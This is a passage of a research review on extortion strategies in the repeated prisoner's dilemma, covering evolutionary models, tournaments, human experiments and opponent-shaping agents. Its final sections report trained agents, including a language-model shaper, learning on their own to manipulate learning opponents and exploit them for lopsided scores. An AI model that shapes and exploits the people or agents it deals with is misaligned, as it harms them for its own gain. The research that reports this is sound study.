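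They named one of these CAPRI, after its five rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment after your own mistake, punish the other player's defection once, recover when someone cooperates after mutual defection, and defect otherwise. CAPRI is evolutionarily robust in populations of any size, and it did very well in their simulations under a wide range of conditions. So a player with a slightly longer memory can avoid being outscored without demanding an unfair share.

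### Recognizing one's own kind

Extortioners would do much better if they could recognize each other and avoid extorting one another. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) calculated the benefit of such recognition, using an equalizer that holds every opponent to 2 points a round.

Without recognition, this equalizer beats win-stay lose-shift by 2.45 points to 2 but still dies out. Both strategies score 2 points against an equalizer, but against a win-stay lose-shift player, another win-stay lose-shift player scores 3 and the equalizer scores only 2.45.

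The equalizer also does badly against constant defectors, who get 2 from it while it gets 0.75. Adami and Hintze then gave equalizers a tag so that they could cooperate with each other and control only outsiders. The tagged equalizers could eliminate constant defectors if they started with more than 20% of the population. But if the defectors could also recognize and cooperate with each other, the equalizers had to start with more than 69% of the population.

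The same calculation works for extortion. If χ = 3 extortioners cooperated with each other, they would earn 3 points from each other and 2.36 from a win-stay lose-shift player, who would earn 1.45 from them. They would eliminate win-stay lose-shift if they started with more than 29% of the population, and they would replace unconditional cooperators even if extortioners were rare at first. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, since other players could copy the tag or learn to imitate the behaviour that the extortioners look for.

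Recognition can evolve without anyone designing it. Knight and colleagues trained three strategies to do well in evolving populations, and two of them developed a "handshake". One opens with two cooperations and a defection, then cooperates if its opponent has done the same. In populations of fourteen where thirteen players used this strategy, it eliminated the remaining player 99.7% of the time on average. Strategies with handshakes were the best at resisting invaders. The best invaders were mostly strategies that never defect first, because a newcomer that defects early loses the cooperation of everyone it meets.

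Adami and Hintze also found that zero-determinant strategies are fragile when strategies can mutate. They started with a population of 1,024 identical equalizers and let the four probabilities change at random. Over 40 runs, the population moved on average towards a fairly generous strategy, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42). Without mutations, the equalizer narrowly beats this strategy, because the equalizer earns 2.125 points against it and the generous strategy earns only 2.11 against itself. But a random change to any of the equalizer's probabilities usually destroys the exact relation between them, and most of the resulting strategies do badly.

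### When the two sides come from different populations

Extortion can succeed in a large population if extortioners never play each other. This is possible when the two sides of the game belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, or a host species and the organisms that live inside it.

Even when the two populations are separate, extortioners need some form of commitment. If hosts adapt as fast as their symbionts (the organisms living inside them), they will switch to constant defection once the symbionts have learned to cooperate, and the symbionts will then stop cooperating.

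Hilbe and colleagues simulated this situation with each host playing against its own group of symbionts. In both species, individuals with higher scores reproduced more often. When the two species evolved at about the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they did better at first because they adjusted quickly to their hosts. In the long run, though, the hosts evolved to extort, the symbionts evolved to cooperate, and the hosts got more than 90% of the surplus. A single extortioner would need an extortion factor above 9 to get that much.

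Slow adaptation has the same effect here as commitment does between two players, but without any intention to extort or to resist temptation. The hosts change too slowly to exploit the symbionts' cooperation before the symbionts can respond. Biologists call this the Red King effect, in contrast to the better-known Red Queen effect, in which species have to keep evolving just to hold their position.

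The 90% figure comes from one set of parameters, and the symbionts in this model cannot leave a host or hold out for better terms. The model doesn't address whether people with AI advisers and people without them would resemble its two populations, but it shows that the usual argument against extortion in large populations fails when extortioners meet only victims.

### Populations on a network

In most of these models, any player can meet any other. In real life, people deal mainly with a few neighbours and tend to copy them, so similar strategies form clusters. Clustering ought to hurt extortioners, since an extortioner surrounded by her imitators earns 1 point a round, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 3.

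*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studies extortion on a square grid of 100 players with four neighbours each. When a player dies, its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, and those with higher scores are slightly more likely to succeed. For χ = 3, the paper's formulas give a single cooperator a 1.20% chance of taking over a grid of extortioners, and give a single extortioner a 0.89% chance of taking over a grid of cooperators. If scores had no effect, each chance would be 1%.

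Mutations are rare in this model, so one strategy usually fills the whole grid. Over a long period, extortioners fill it about 43% of the time when the extortion factor χ is 3. This share grows with χ but never exceeds half.

Chen and colleagues then added an unbending strategy, (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), against which greater demands lower an extortioner's own score. These are the long-run shares that follow from their formulas:

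| | χ = 3 | No limit on χ |
|---|---|---|
| Unbending players | 39% | 39% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 36% | 33% |
| Extortioners | 25% | 28% |

Greedier extortioners gain a little, but only at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. The unbending players keep their share whatever the extortion factor.

All of these shares are fairly close to a third because scores have a very weak effect on survival in this model, an assumption Chen and colleagues needed for their formulas. They note that with stronger selection, the strategies could coexist for a very long time, and the outcome could be found only by simulation. The model also has no players who always defect, and unconditional cooperators would probably do much worse if it did. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier simulations on networks with more strategies also found that extortion can be an intermediate step toward cooperation.

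### Tournaments since 2012

In a tournament, players don't copy each other's strategies, so a strategy's result depends on the opponents the organizers chose. Stewart and Plotkin ran a tournament with 19 strategies in 2012. An extortioner with χ = 2 won many of its matches, but a generous zero-determinant strategy had the highest average score.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, included both of these strategies in a much larger tournament with 204 entries:

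| Strategy | Matches won | Average score | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained strategy | 23% | 2.94 | 1 |
| Unbending (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12) | 21% | 2.91 | 4 |
| Generous zero-determinant | 0% | 2.72 | 31 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 2.64 | 69 |
| Extortioner, χ = 2 | 85% | 1.82 | 200 |
| Extortioner, χ = 4 | 87% | 1.82 | 201 |
| Extortioner, χ = 3 | 86% | 1.81 | 202 |
| Always defect | 93% | 1.81 | 203 |

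The extortioners won most of their matches but finished almost last. They spent about two thirds of their rounds in mutual defection, because most of the other strategies retaliate and few learn to give in. This is good evidence that extortion fails against a varied field of finished programs, but we can infer little from it about how extortion would do against a learner.

Knight and colleagues also tested whether the winners practised extortion selectively. Most of the winners remember more than one round, so they can't be zero-determinant strategies in the strict sense. The team therefore recorded how often each program cooperated after each of the four outcomes in each match, and calculated how far these four frequencies were from the nearest set that satisfies the extortion formula.

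The top strategies played nothing like extortioners against each other, but came much closer to extortion against weaker opponents. Knight and colleagues conclude that the best strategies extort weak opponents and cooperate with strong ones. The strategies learned this behavior by being trained to maximize their scores, without anyone programming it in.

This is plausible, but the measure can't always distinguish extortion from other tough behaviour. Tit-for-tat satisfies the formula exactly, with χ = 1, and constant defection comes close. Against the weakest opponents, the top strategies also spent many rounds in mutual defection, which earns them no surplus. Short matches make extortion harder to identify. In one sample of 20 rounds, an extortioner whose true strategy was (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) appeared to be playing (1, 1/5, 3/8, 0), which doesn't satisfy the formula.

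A single tournament has only one field of opponents, so Glynatsi and colleagues ran 45,600 tournaments, each with between 3 and 195 strategies drawn at random. Some had a fixed number of rounds and others ended at random, with or without random errors. No zero-determinant strategy was among the top 15 in any of these four formats. The winners usually cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament, so the best amount of cooperation depended on the other players. When matches ended at random, however, some winners cooperated much less than average.

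Ten of the top 15 strategies in the standard format were trained by computer against many of the same programs they later faced in the tournaments, so their success isn't surprising. A program that had never faced these opponents might not have been able to distinguish the ones it could safely exploit.

### A strategy found by reinforcement learning

Most well-known strategies came from intuition or from mathematics that works only for strategies with short memories. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) had software agents search among strategies with two-round memories. The agents played 20-round games against each other and against established strategies. Training rewarded the agents for high scores and for outscoring their opponents.

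Although half of this goal was to beat the other player, the strategy Su and colleagues found, which they call "memory-two bilateral reciprocity", is closer to tit-for-tat than to extortion. It copies the opponent's last move, with two exceptions. It cooperates again if it cooperated in the first round and the opponent defected, and it cooperates once after two rounds of mutual defection to try to break the deadlock.

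The new strategy competed in an evolving population with seven established strategies and eight zero-determinant ones. Without it, a generous form of tit-for-tat became the most common strategy, and the average score rose to 2.90. With it, the new strategy took over and the average reached 2.94. The extortioners disappeared in both cases.

The strategy succeeds only in populations of more than about 150 players and in matches long enough for cooperation to develop. In matches of 1,000 rounds, it took over in about 90% of runs, and generous tit-for-tat took over in the rest. When 5% of moves went wrong, the two strategies shared the population. It also lost its advantage in games where taking turns defecting scores higher than steady cooperation, because it had learned only in a game where steady cooperation scores higher.

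The new strategy is also easy to exploit in a single match. A player who always defects can get it to cooperate in every third round, and so averages 2.33 points per round to its 0.67. In a large population, the defector gains little from this, because players using the new strategy earn nearly 3 points each per round against one another. In a match against a single defector, a player using the strategy has no such partners to make up the loss.

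## Experiments with people in repeated dilemmas

Researchers run experiments with people to learn how they respond to extortion, which simulations and tournaments can't show. In the simplest experiments, a computer plays a zero-determinant strategy against a person, and the researchers see how readily the person gives in. In others, people play each other, and the researchers look for extortioners among them.

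### People against four fixed programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reported the first experiment of this kind. Sixty first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, earning 10 cents a point. They knew they would play many rounds, but the instructions didn't reveal that their opponent was a computer.

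Two of the programs were extortioners, with extortion factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous strategies with the same factors. A person would earn the most against each of the four by cooperating in every round.

| Program | Chance of cooperating after CC, CD, DC, DD (program's move first) | Program's earnings per round if the person always cooperates | Program's actual earnings per round | People's cooperation |
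|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 0.692, 0, 0.538, 0 | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents | 30% |
| Mild extortion | 0.857, 0, 0.786, 0 | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents | 40% |
| Mild generosity | 1, 0.077, 1, 0.154 | 30 cents | 23.5 cents | 65% |
| Strong generosity | 1, 0.182, 1, 0.364 | 30 cents | 23.7 cents | 70% |

Both extortioners outscored the people they faced, as the theory implies they must. The strong one earned 19.2 cents a round, while its opponents earned about 13. But both extortioners earned less than either generous program, because people cooperated with the extortioners only 34% of the time, compared with 68% for the generous programs. The strong extortioner got only about a third of the surplus it would have earned against a person who always cooperated.

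The gap in cooperation also widened during the game. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against the extortioners, it rose from 30% to 40%, which could be due to chance. A third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one person in thirty facing a generous program.

### Why refusing counts as punishment

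When two people play each other and one defects, we usually can't tell whether that player is greedy, cautious or angry. Defecting may also be the best reply to the other's strategy. In this experiment, the researchers knew the programs' strategies, so they could tell that a person who defected was losing money by it.

Hilbe and colleagues estimated that when people facing the strong extortioner cooperated ten percentage points less, they lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Each cent they gave up therefore cost the program about 2.6 cents. Economists call this costly punishment, and the ratio is similar to those in experiments where people can pay to have someone else fined.

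It is less clear that people meant it as punishment, because someone who hasn't worked out that cooperating would earn them more isn't knowingly giving anything up. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions, but they may not have known how much they were giving up.

### Longer games and a disclosed computer

The 2014 result might have depended on the short game or on people's belief that they were playing another person. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested both possibilities with 256 students at Zhejiang University in China. Each student played either the strong extortioner or the strong generous program, for either 60 or 500 rounds. The researchers told half the students that they would play a fixed computer program, and the other half only that they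 would play a fixed opponent. The combinations of program, game length and instructions made eight groups of 32.

| Rounds | Did people know it was a computer? | Program with the higher score | People's cooperation with the extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous | No clear trend |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 500 | No | Generous | Fell over time |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate | Rose over time |

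The condition in the first row is close to a repeat of the 2014 experiment, and it gave the same result in a different country. The extortionate program did better than the generous one only when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. In that condition it averaged 2.943 points a round, against 2.263 for the generous program. Its average rose to 3.127 in the last 60 rounds, slightly more than it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

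*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, an earlier paper by Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), describes the two long games with disclosure in more detail. People averaged 1.70 points a round against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. They cooperated about equally often with both, 68% of the time with the extortioner and 65% with the generous program. With each program, cooperation was about 20 percentage points higher in the last hundred rounds than in the first hundred.

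This is good evidence that people can learn to give in to an extortioner, but it doesn't show that extortion is the best strategy against them. Over the whole game, the extortioner averaged slightly less than the 3 points that two steady cooperators each get. Neither experiment included tit-for-tat or any other strategy that enforces equal scores. The generous program is also unusually easy to beat, because it bears most of the loss whenever people defect.

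### Slow learning or a sense of fairness

People may have refused to cooperate with extortioners because they hadn't learned that it would pay, or because they objected to the terms.

Xu and colleagues show why learning could be slow. Against the strong extortioner, a person can expect these points in the current round:

| What happened in the last round | If the person cooperates now | If the person defects now |
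|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2.08 | 3.77 |
| Only the person cooperated | 1.61 | 3.15 |
| The person defected | 0 | 1 |

Defecting always earns more points in the current round. The reward for cooperating comes in the next round, when a person who has just cooperated can expect at least 1.61 points, compared with at most 1 for a person who has just defected. Someone who judges each move by its immediate result will therefore learn to defect, much as a no-regret learner does.

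A person has to cooperate for a while to discover that it earns more than defecting. Someone who cooperated for 20 rounds in a row would almost always earn more than a constant defector. But they would earn nothing in about seven of those rounds, and many people may give up before they see the benefit.

Some people make mistakes even when they know exactly what their opponent will do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots that cooperated until the other player defected once and then defected for the rest of the game. The players knew the robots' strategy, but some defected and later went back to cooperating, which could only lose them points. Players who scored higher on a measure of cognition made this mistake less often.

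People learned to cooperate with the generous programs but not with the extortioners, and slow learning doesn't obviously explain why. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 data and found that in the first three rounds, people cooperated 31% of the time with both the strong extortioner and the strong generous program. In the last three, they cooperated 33% of the time with the extortioner and 85% of the time with the generous program. Financial incentives can't explain this difference, since a person gains at least as much by cooperating with the extortioner as with the generous program.

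McAvoy and colleagues then simulated two kinds of learner facing the same programs. A selfish learner came to cooperate with both. A learner using their team-learning rule, which also takes fairness into account, cooperated fully only with the generous program, as people did. With the two milder programs, where the scores are less unequal, people's cooperation rates were closer together, at 40% and 65%. That also fits the fairness explanation, but each of these groups had only 14 people.

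The simulation rules out only selfish learners who can tell which changes will raise their long-run score. Those who can't tell may find the generous program easier to understand, because it always cooperates after the person does, whereas the strong extortioner does so only 54% to 69% of the time.

People may also just be in the habit of returning what they get. In the 2014 experiment, they cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% after it had defected. A person who followed only these two probabilities would cooperate in about 33% of rounds with the strong extortioner and 65% with the strong generous program. The actual figures were 30% and 70%. The two probabilities are averages over everyone in the experiment, so this calculation doesn't show what any one person was doing. But it does show that people could have behaved as they did without noticing that the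 scores were unequal.

The experiment in China suggests that no single explanation is enough. If people only needed more time, those who played 500 rounds without knowing about the computer should have become more cooperative with the extortioner, but they became less so. If they only objected to unfair treatment by another person, disclosure should have been enough in the short game. Yet in 60 rounds, people who knew about the computer still cooperated less with the extortioner than with the generous program. (McAvoy and colleagues write that disclosure makes this difference disappear altogether, which is true only of the long game.)

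The most likely explanation is that resentment or the habit of reciprocity keeps people from trying steady cooperation long enough to find out that it earns them more. When participants knew their opponent was a computer and played 500 rounds, they cooperated 61% of the time even when the extortioner had just defected.

Disclosure also told people that their opponent was a machine, which may make unfairness less insulting, and that its program was fixed, which makes refusal pointless. Press and Dyson's extortioner who goes to lunch depends on the second fact. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a human opponent with a fixed strategy would have the same effect. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (*Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, 2024) likewise found in online experiments with learning algorithms that people's cooperation depends on both the type of opponent and its strategy.

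Pulcu (2024), in *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, reanalysed how 50 people made offers to computerized opponents in the ultimatum game. When Pulcu modelled these exchanges as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people were more cooperative than their opponents and failed to overcome extortion by the selfish ones. This evidence is weaker because the participants never actually played a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

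### Extortion by people with more power

Unlike a program, a person has to discover extortion and feel comfortable using it. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) gave one member of each group more power than the others to see whether people would extort each other. The 167 participants were again biology students in Kiel and Hamburg, and the payoffs were the same as in 2014.

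In every group, a "double player" played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two "single players" for 60 rounds. In 29 of the 46 groups, a third single player sat out and earned nothing. Every ten rounds, the double player could swap this person with one of the other two.

This option makes refusing riskier for a single player. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, someone who always defects gets at least 10 cents a round. Here they could get nothing if the double player moved on to someone more willing.

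| | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Double player's earnings per interaction | 20.7 cents | 24.3 cents |
| Single players' earnings per interaction | 18.8 cents | 19.4 cents |
| Double players classed as extortioners | 1 of 17 | 13 of 29 |

Hilbe and colleagues classed a double player as an extortioner if that player cooperated at least 10% less than their single players and if the least cooperative single player in the group earned less than the most cooperative one. The second condition meant that an extortioner still had to make it worthwhile for the others to cooperate.

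Double players replaced 51% of the single players who had cooperated in at most half of the last ten rounds, and 17% of those who had cooperated more. In questionnaires, single players said they knew they had to appease the double player. The few who tried to resist an extortioner usually soon lost their place, and many of those replaced later regretted how they had played.

The 13 extortioners cooperated 37% of the time, and the single players facing them cooperated 59% of the time. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction, compared with 22.1 for the 16 double players who didn't extort. The single players facing extortioners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those in the other groups.

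Hilbe and colleagues treat the 5-cent difference between the two kinds of double player as the net benefit of extortion. That estimate may be too high, because nobody assigned players to extort. A double player who happened to have compliant partners was more likely both to meet the definition of extortion and to earn a lot. Comparing the groups with and without the replacement option is safer, and in that comparison the double players' advantage is 3.6 cents.

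Single players who were in the game did about equally well with and without the option. But one of the three was always sitting out, so their average across the whole group was only about 13 cents a round. A slight majority of double players had this power and didn't use it to extort.

### A bonus for finishing ahead

People with equal power may still extort if they have a reason to outscore their partner. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 students in Kiel for 49 rounds at the usual 10 cents a point. In some pairs, one player could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than their partner over the whole game. In others, either player could win it. The remaining pairs had no bonus.

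| | No bonus | One player can win it | Either player can win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per player per round, before the bonus | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

When only one player could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players won it. Becks and Milinski found signs of extortion among the players who finished well ahead. These players' partners earned more by cooperating more, but the leading players gained even more from that cooperation. In the pairs without a bonus, Becks and Milinski found no clear extortioners, and nine players' behaviour resembled a generous strategy.

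Partners often resisted by defecting, but this didn't make the extortioners fairer. When only one player could win the bonus, nearly all the extortioners returned cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, whereas the rate stayed about the same when either player could win it.

Resistance did reduce extortioners' earnings. Before the bonus, they earned less than the generous players in the other pairs, and only the extra €10 made extortion worthwhile. The bonus was large, since the average player in the groups with a bonus earned a little over €9 from all 49 rounds. It gave people a financial reason to finish ahead, and even unbending strategies can't deter players with that motive.

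Becks and Milinski acknowledge that this wasn't extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. They also chose which players to test partly by whether those players had finished at least 10% ahead, which makes a pattern of extortion easier to find. The effect of the bonus on cooperation doesn't depend on that choice, so it is more secure.

The extortioners were also less popular as partners. After the game, players rated how much they would like to play with their partner again, from 1 for "very much" to 7 for "not at all". Extortioners received an average rating of 5.1 when only they could win the bonus, while generous players in the pairs without a bonus received 2.0. Such dislike could hurt an extortioner more in a longer relationship, or where people can choose their partners, than it did in this experiment.

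### Extortion that partners can see in advance

Zero-determinant extortion is hard for people to work out for themselves. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) therefore uses a game with a much simpler form of it. In this trust game, a truster and a trustee choose at the same time whether to cooperate. The truster does best by cooperating if the trustee cooperates at least a quarter of the time. The trustee never gains by cooperating in a single round, but needs a good record of cooperation to get the truster to cooperate later.

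A trustee can extort by cooperating, for example, 75% of the time. If trusters keep cooperating, the trustee gets the mutual-cooperation payoff of 4 in most rounds and more than 4 in the rest.

Whether this works depends on what trusters can see. If they know that the trustee has cooperated in 75% of past rounds, they still do best by cooperating, and they can stop if the rate falls too low. These strategies can form a Nash equilibrium. But if they see only the trustee's last move, they can't tell a 75% cooperator who has just defected from someone who never cooperates. If trusters forgive defection, the trustee should always defect, and if they punish it, the trustee loses by defecting even occasionally. In that case, no equilibrium gives the trustee more than 4.

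The 112 participants, students at the University of Trento in Italy, kept the same role throughout but had a new random partner in every round. They first played at least 20 rounds themselves, then wrote simple instructions for a computer to play on their behalf.

| | Trusters see the overall rate | Trusters see only the last move |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | 29 | 27 |
| Averaged more than 4 when playing themselves | 10 (34%) | 0 |
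| Averaged more than 4 when the computer played for them | 17 (59%) | 0 |

When trusters could see the overall rate, 52% of the trustees told the computer to cooperate exactly 75% of the time. No truster insisted on full cooperation, and the most common rule was to cooperate if the trustee had done so at least half of the time. About a fifth accepted a rate of only 25%, at which cooperating earned them no more than mutual defection would have. In ultimatum games, by contrast, an equal split is usually the most common offer, and rarely more than 10% of people accept the worst offers, according to D’Arcangelo and colleagues.

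Even when trusters saw only the last move, 48% of trustees told the computer to try some form of extortion. It didn't work, because most trusters responded with something like tit-for-tat. So people will attempt extortion without a special bonus, although Becks and Milinski's results had suggested they need one. Whether they succeed depends heavily on the rules of the game.

### When people gave in

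People were much more willing to accept unequal terms when refusing could cost them all their remaining money. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied this in a game modelled on climate negotiations. In its simplest version, six players start with €40 each and pay into a common account over ten rounds. If the total reaches €120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, they have a 90% chance of losing it all.

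A fair share is €20. In one group, three players paid in €44 between them instead of €60, and the other three made up the difference by paying €76. Those who paid more kept about €14.70 each, and those who paid less kept about €25.30. If the more generous players had refused to cover the gap, they would probably have lost everything.

Forty-five groups played the game three times, some with six players, some with 18, and some with six elected representatives who each played for three people. In 73 of the 135 games, the fairer players fully covered the shortfall. They paid in more as they gained experience, while the selfish players did not. After the first game, voters tended to re-elect the representatives who had contributed less.

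Milinski and colleagues suggest that people gave in more than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because resisting was much riskier. That is plausible, though the games differ in many other ways. Extortion worked less well in the groups of 18, where one person has less influence over the rest than in the groups of six. The others covered the shortfall in 19 of 45 games in the larger groups, compared with 31 of 45 in the smaller ones.

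Refusing also gave people little bargaining power in the other experiments where they gave in. The students who played 500 rounds against a disclosed program could not change it. A single player who resisted a double player could lose their place to someone else. The trusters in Trento met a different trustee in each round, so a truster who refused bad terms gave up points immediately, while any improvement in the trustee's behaviour would mostly benefit other people.

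People resisted most when they had the same partner throughout and could hope to change that partner's behaviour. This happened in the 2014 experiment, where the partner's behaviour would not change, and in the pairs competing for a bonus, where the extortioner had too much to gain by continuing to extort. So people seem to respond to whether refusal might work, as well as to how unfair the terms are. This is an interpretation, because the researchers didn't vary the chance that refusal would work separately from other factors.

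### Students and small sums

All participants in the five main experiments were university students. The German and Chinese results agree where conditions were nearly the same, which is somewhat reassuring, but students are younger and more used to tests and puzzles than most people. If understanding the opponent matters as much as Duffy and colleagues' results suggest, other groups might take longer to learn that giving in earns them more. They would then be harder to extort by this method, but not necessarily better off, since they would also miss the gains from cooperating.

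The sums were small. Someone who always defected against the strong extortioner in the 2014 experiment, instead of always cooperating, gave up about €5.40 over the whole game and still took home a €10 fee for turning up. Many people would pay that much to avoid being taken advantage of. The experiment doesn't show whether they would give up a tenth of their income for the same reason. Higher stakes make refusal more expensive but also make unequal treatment more serious.

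The participants who knew they were playing a computer also had no reason to think anyone received its winnings. People might be less accommodating towards a program that earns money for a company or another person.

Finally, the people facing extortion couldn't walk away. Wang and colleagues remark that people can't avoid extortion by such a program unless they can leave the game. In ordinary life people often can leave, and they can also complain or warn others. An extortioner who might lose her partner would have to offer better terms than one whose partner has to stay for 500 rounds.

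## Experiments with agents trained to shape other learners

The students who faced extortionate programs played against strategies that researchers had taken from Press and Dyson's theory. A software agent can also work out for itself, with enough practice, how to profit from an opponent who learns. In opponent shaping, researchers train one agent to influence how another learns, without having to tell it anything about extortion.

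### How an agent learns to shape

An ordinary learning agent plays a repeated game for a fixed number of rounds, called an episode, then adjusts its strategy in the direction that would have earned it more. A shaper plays a series of episodes, called a trial, against an opponent that adjusts in this way after each episode. The shaper's reward is its total over the trial, and it changes its own strategy only when the trial ends.

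Suppose a trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, with the usual payoffs. An agent that always defects might get 5 points a round in the first episode, before its opponent learns to defect too, and 1 point a round in the other four, for a total of 180. An agent that cooperates and keeps its opponent cooperating gets 3 points a round, for a total of 300. An ordinary learner would consider only the first episode, in which defecting earns 100 points and cooperating earns 60.

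A shaper can also remember earlier episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) explains that this memory lets the shaper observe the results of the other player's learning. Ann could plan against Ben because she knew his rule, but a shaper has to discover over many trials which treatment makes its opponent more cooperative.

### How machines found tit-for-tat and extortion

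*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the first well-known method of this kind, usually called LOLA. Each agent assumes that the other is about to take one ordinary learning step, calculates how that step depends on its own current strategy, and changes its strategy to score well after the step. This calculation doesn't require running whole trials. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners ended up defecting, but *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat.

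However, when two LOLA agents play each other, each mistakes the other for an ordinary learner, even though both are trying to shape their opponent's learning. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, which learns from whole trials and doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule. M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover zero-determinant extortion. It scored more than the mutual-cooperation payoff against every opponent tested, including LOLA agents, but two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, reports that the researchers hadn't expected M-FOS to find the strategy, which theorists had discovered only ten years earlier.

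According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), once its opponent cooperated consistently, M-FOS switched back and forth between an extortionate strategy and outright defection, and the opponent's behaviour swung in response. This switching earned M-FOS some of the extra points that a player committed to extortion passes up.

### How closely the learned strategies match extortion

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, measured how closely learned shaping resembles extortion in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Both players used memory-one strategies. The shapers learned to draw ordinary learners into cooperating on terms that favored the shaper, even when the shapers started out defecting every time.

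The team took the final strategies from 64 training runs and adjusted the extortion formula's two parameters, χ and φ, to fit each one as closely as possible. Each strategy consists of four probabilities, so two parameters aren't enough to match most strategies. The formula fitted the learned strategies well and 64 random strategies badly.

Meulemans and colleagues didn't expect their shapers to match Press and Dyson's formula exactly, partly because the shapers earned points throughout the opponent's learning. The formula concerns only long-run scores, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of teaching the opponent quickly. A good fit also doesn't prove that a strategy is unfair, since tit-for-tat fits too. The unequal results against ordinary learners justify describing the shapers' behavior as extortion.

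The researchers then trained agents with longer memories in trials of 20 episodes, each lasting ten rounds. These agents taught their opponents to defect less, then exploited them towards the end of each trial.

M-FOS's learning rule failed in this setting, and its agents defected from the start. The opponents learned from 16 games at a time, so any single move had little effect on what they learned. Meulemans and colleagues found that the rule gave too much weight to points in the current episode and didn't pick up this small effect. Agents therefore don't always discover extortion when it would earn them more points.

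### A language model that earned more than an extortioner could

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, were the first to try shaping with large language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The researchers described the payoffs in words and asked each copy to reply with a single letter, C or D.

Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent saw only the result of the previous round, and reinforcement learning adjusted it after every episode to raise its score. The shaper also saw how often each of the four outcomes had occurred so far in the trial. The researchers' method, ShapeLLM, adjusted it only at the end of the trial, to raise its total. After training, each pair played 100 more games:

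| Pair | First player's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary learner with extra information, ordinary learner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper, ordinary learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| The same, with the payoffs shown as a table | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| The same, with the two moves listed in reverse order | 3.99 | 0.02 |

The payoffs in this game were 4, 3, 1 and 0, so 3.96 is almost the maximum. No extortioner could have earned that much. Suppose Y always cooperates and X defects in a share t of rounds. X then averages 3 + t and Y averages 3 − 3t. An extortioner enforces s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1), so

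2 + t = χ(2 − 3t), which gives t = 2(χ − 1)/(3χ + 1).

With χ = 3, she defects in 40% of rounds and earns 3.4, while Y earns 1.8. As χ grows without limit, her defection rate t approaches 2/3, her score approaches 11/3 (about 3.67), and his approaches 1. She can't go beyond these limits, because no point on her line gives her more than 1 and him less than 1.

The same ceiling applies to any fixed strategy if the opponent finds its best reply, since the opponent can always get at least 1 by defecting. The shaper exceeded this ceiling only because its opponent played badly. Judging from the scores, the shaper defected against a cooperating opponent in about 97% of rounds. The opponent would have earned at least ten times as much by always defecting.

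During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then let it decline slowly. The opponent probably failed to react because it was cooperating nearly every time and so had few chances to find out that defecting would score higher. Garcia Segura and colleagues met a similar problem when they listed the moves in reverse order. Both players began by cooperating 99% of the time, and in some runs they didn't change until the researchers added a bonus for experimenting. A no-regret learner would have gone back to defecting, so the figure of 3.96 partly reflects the weakness of this particular learner.

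The result was otherwise fairly robust. The researchers varied the letters used for the two moves to create opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper averaged 3.97 against them, though it took longer to exploit the less cooperative ones.

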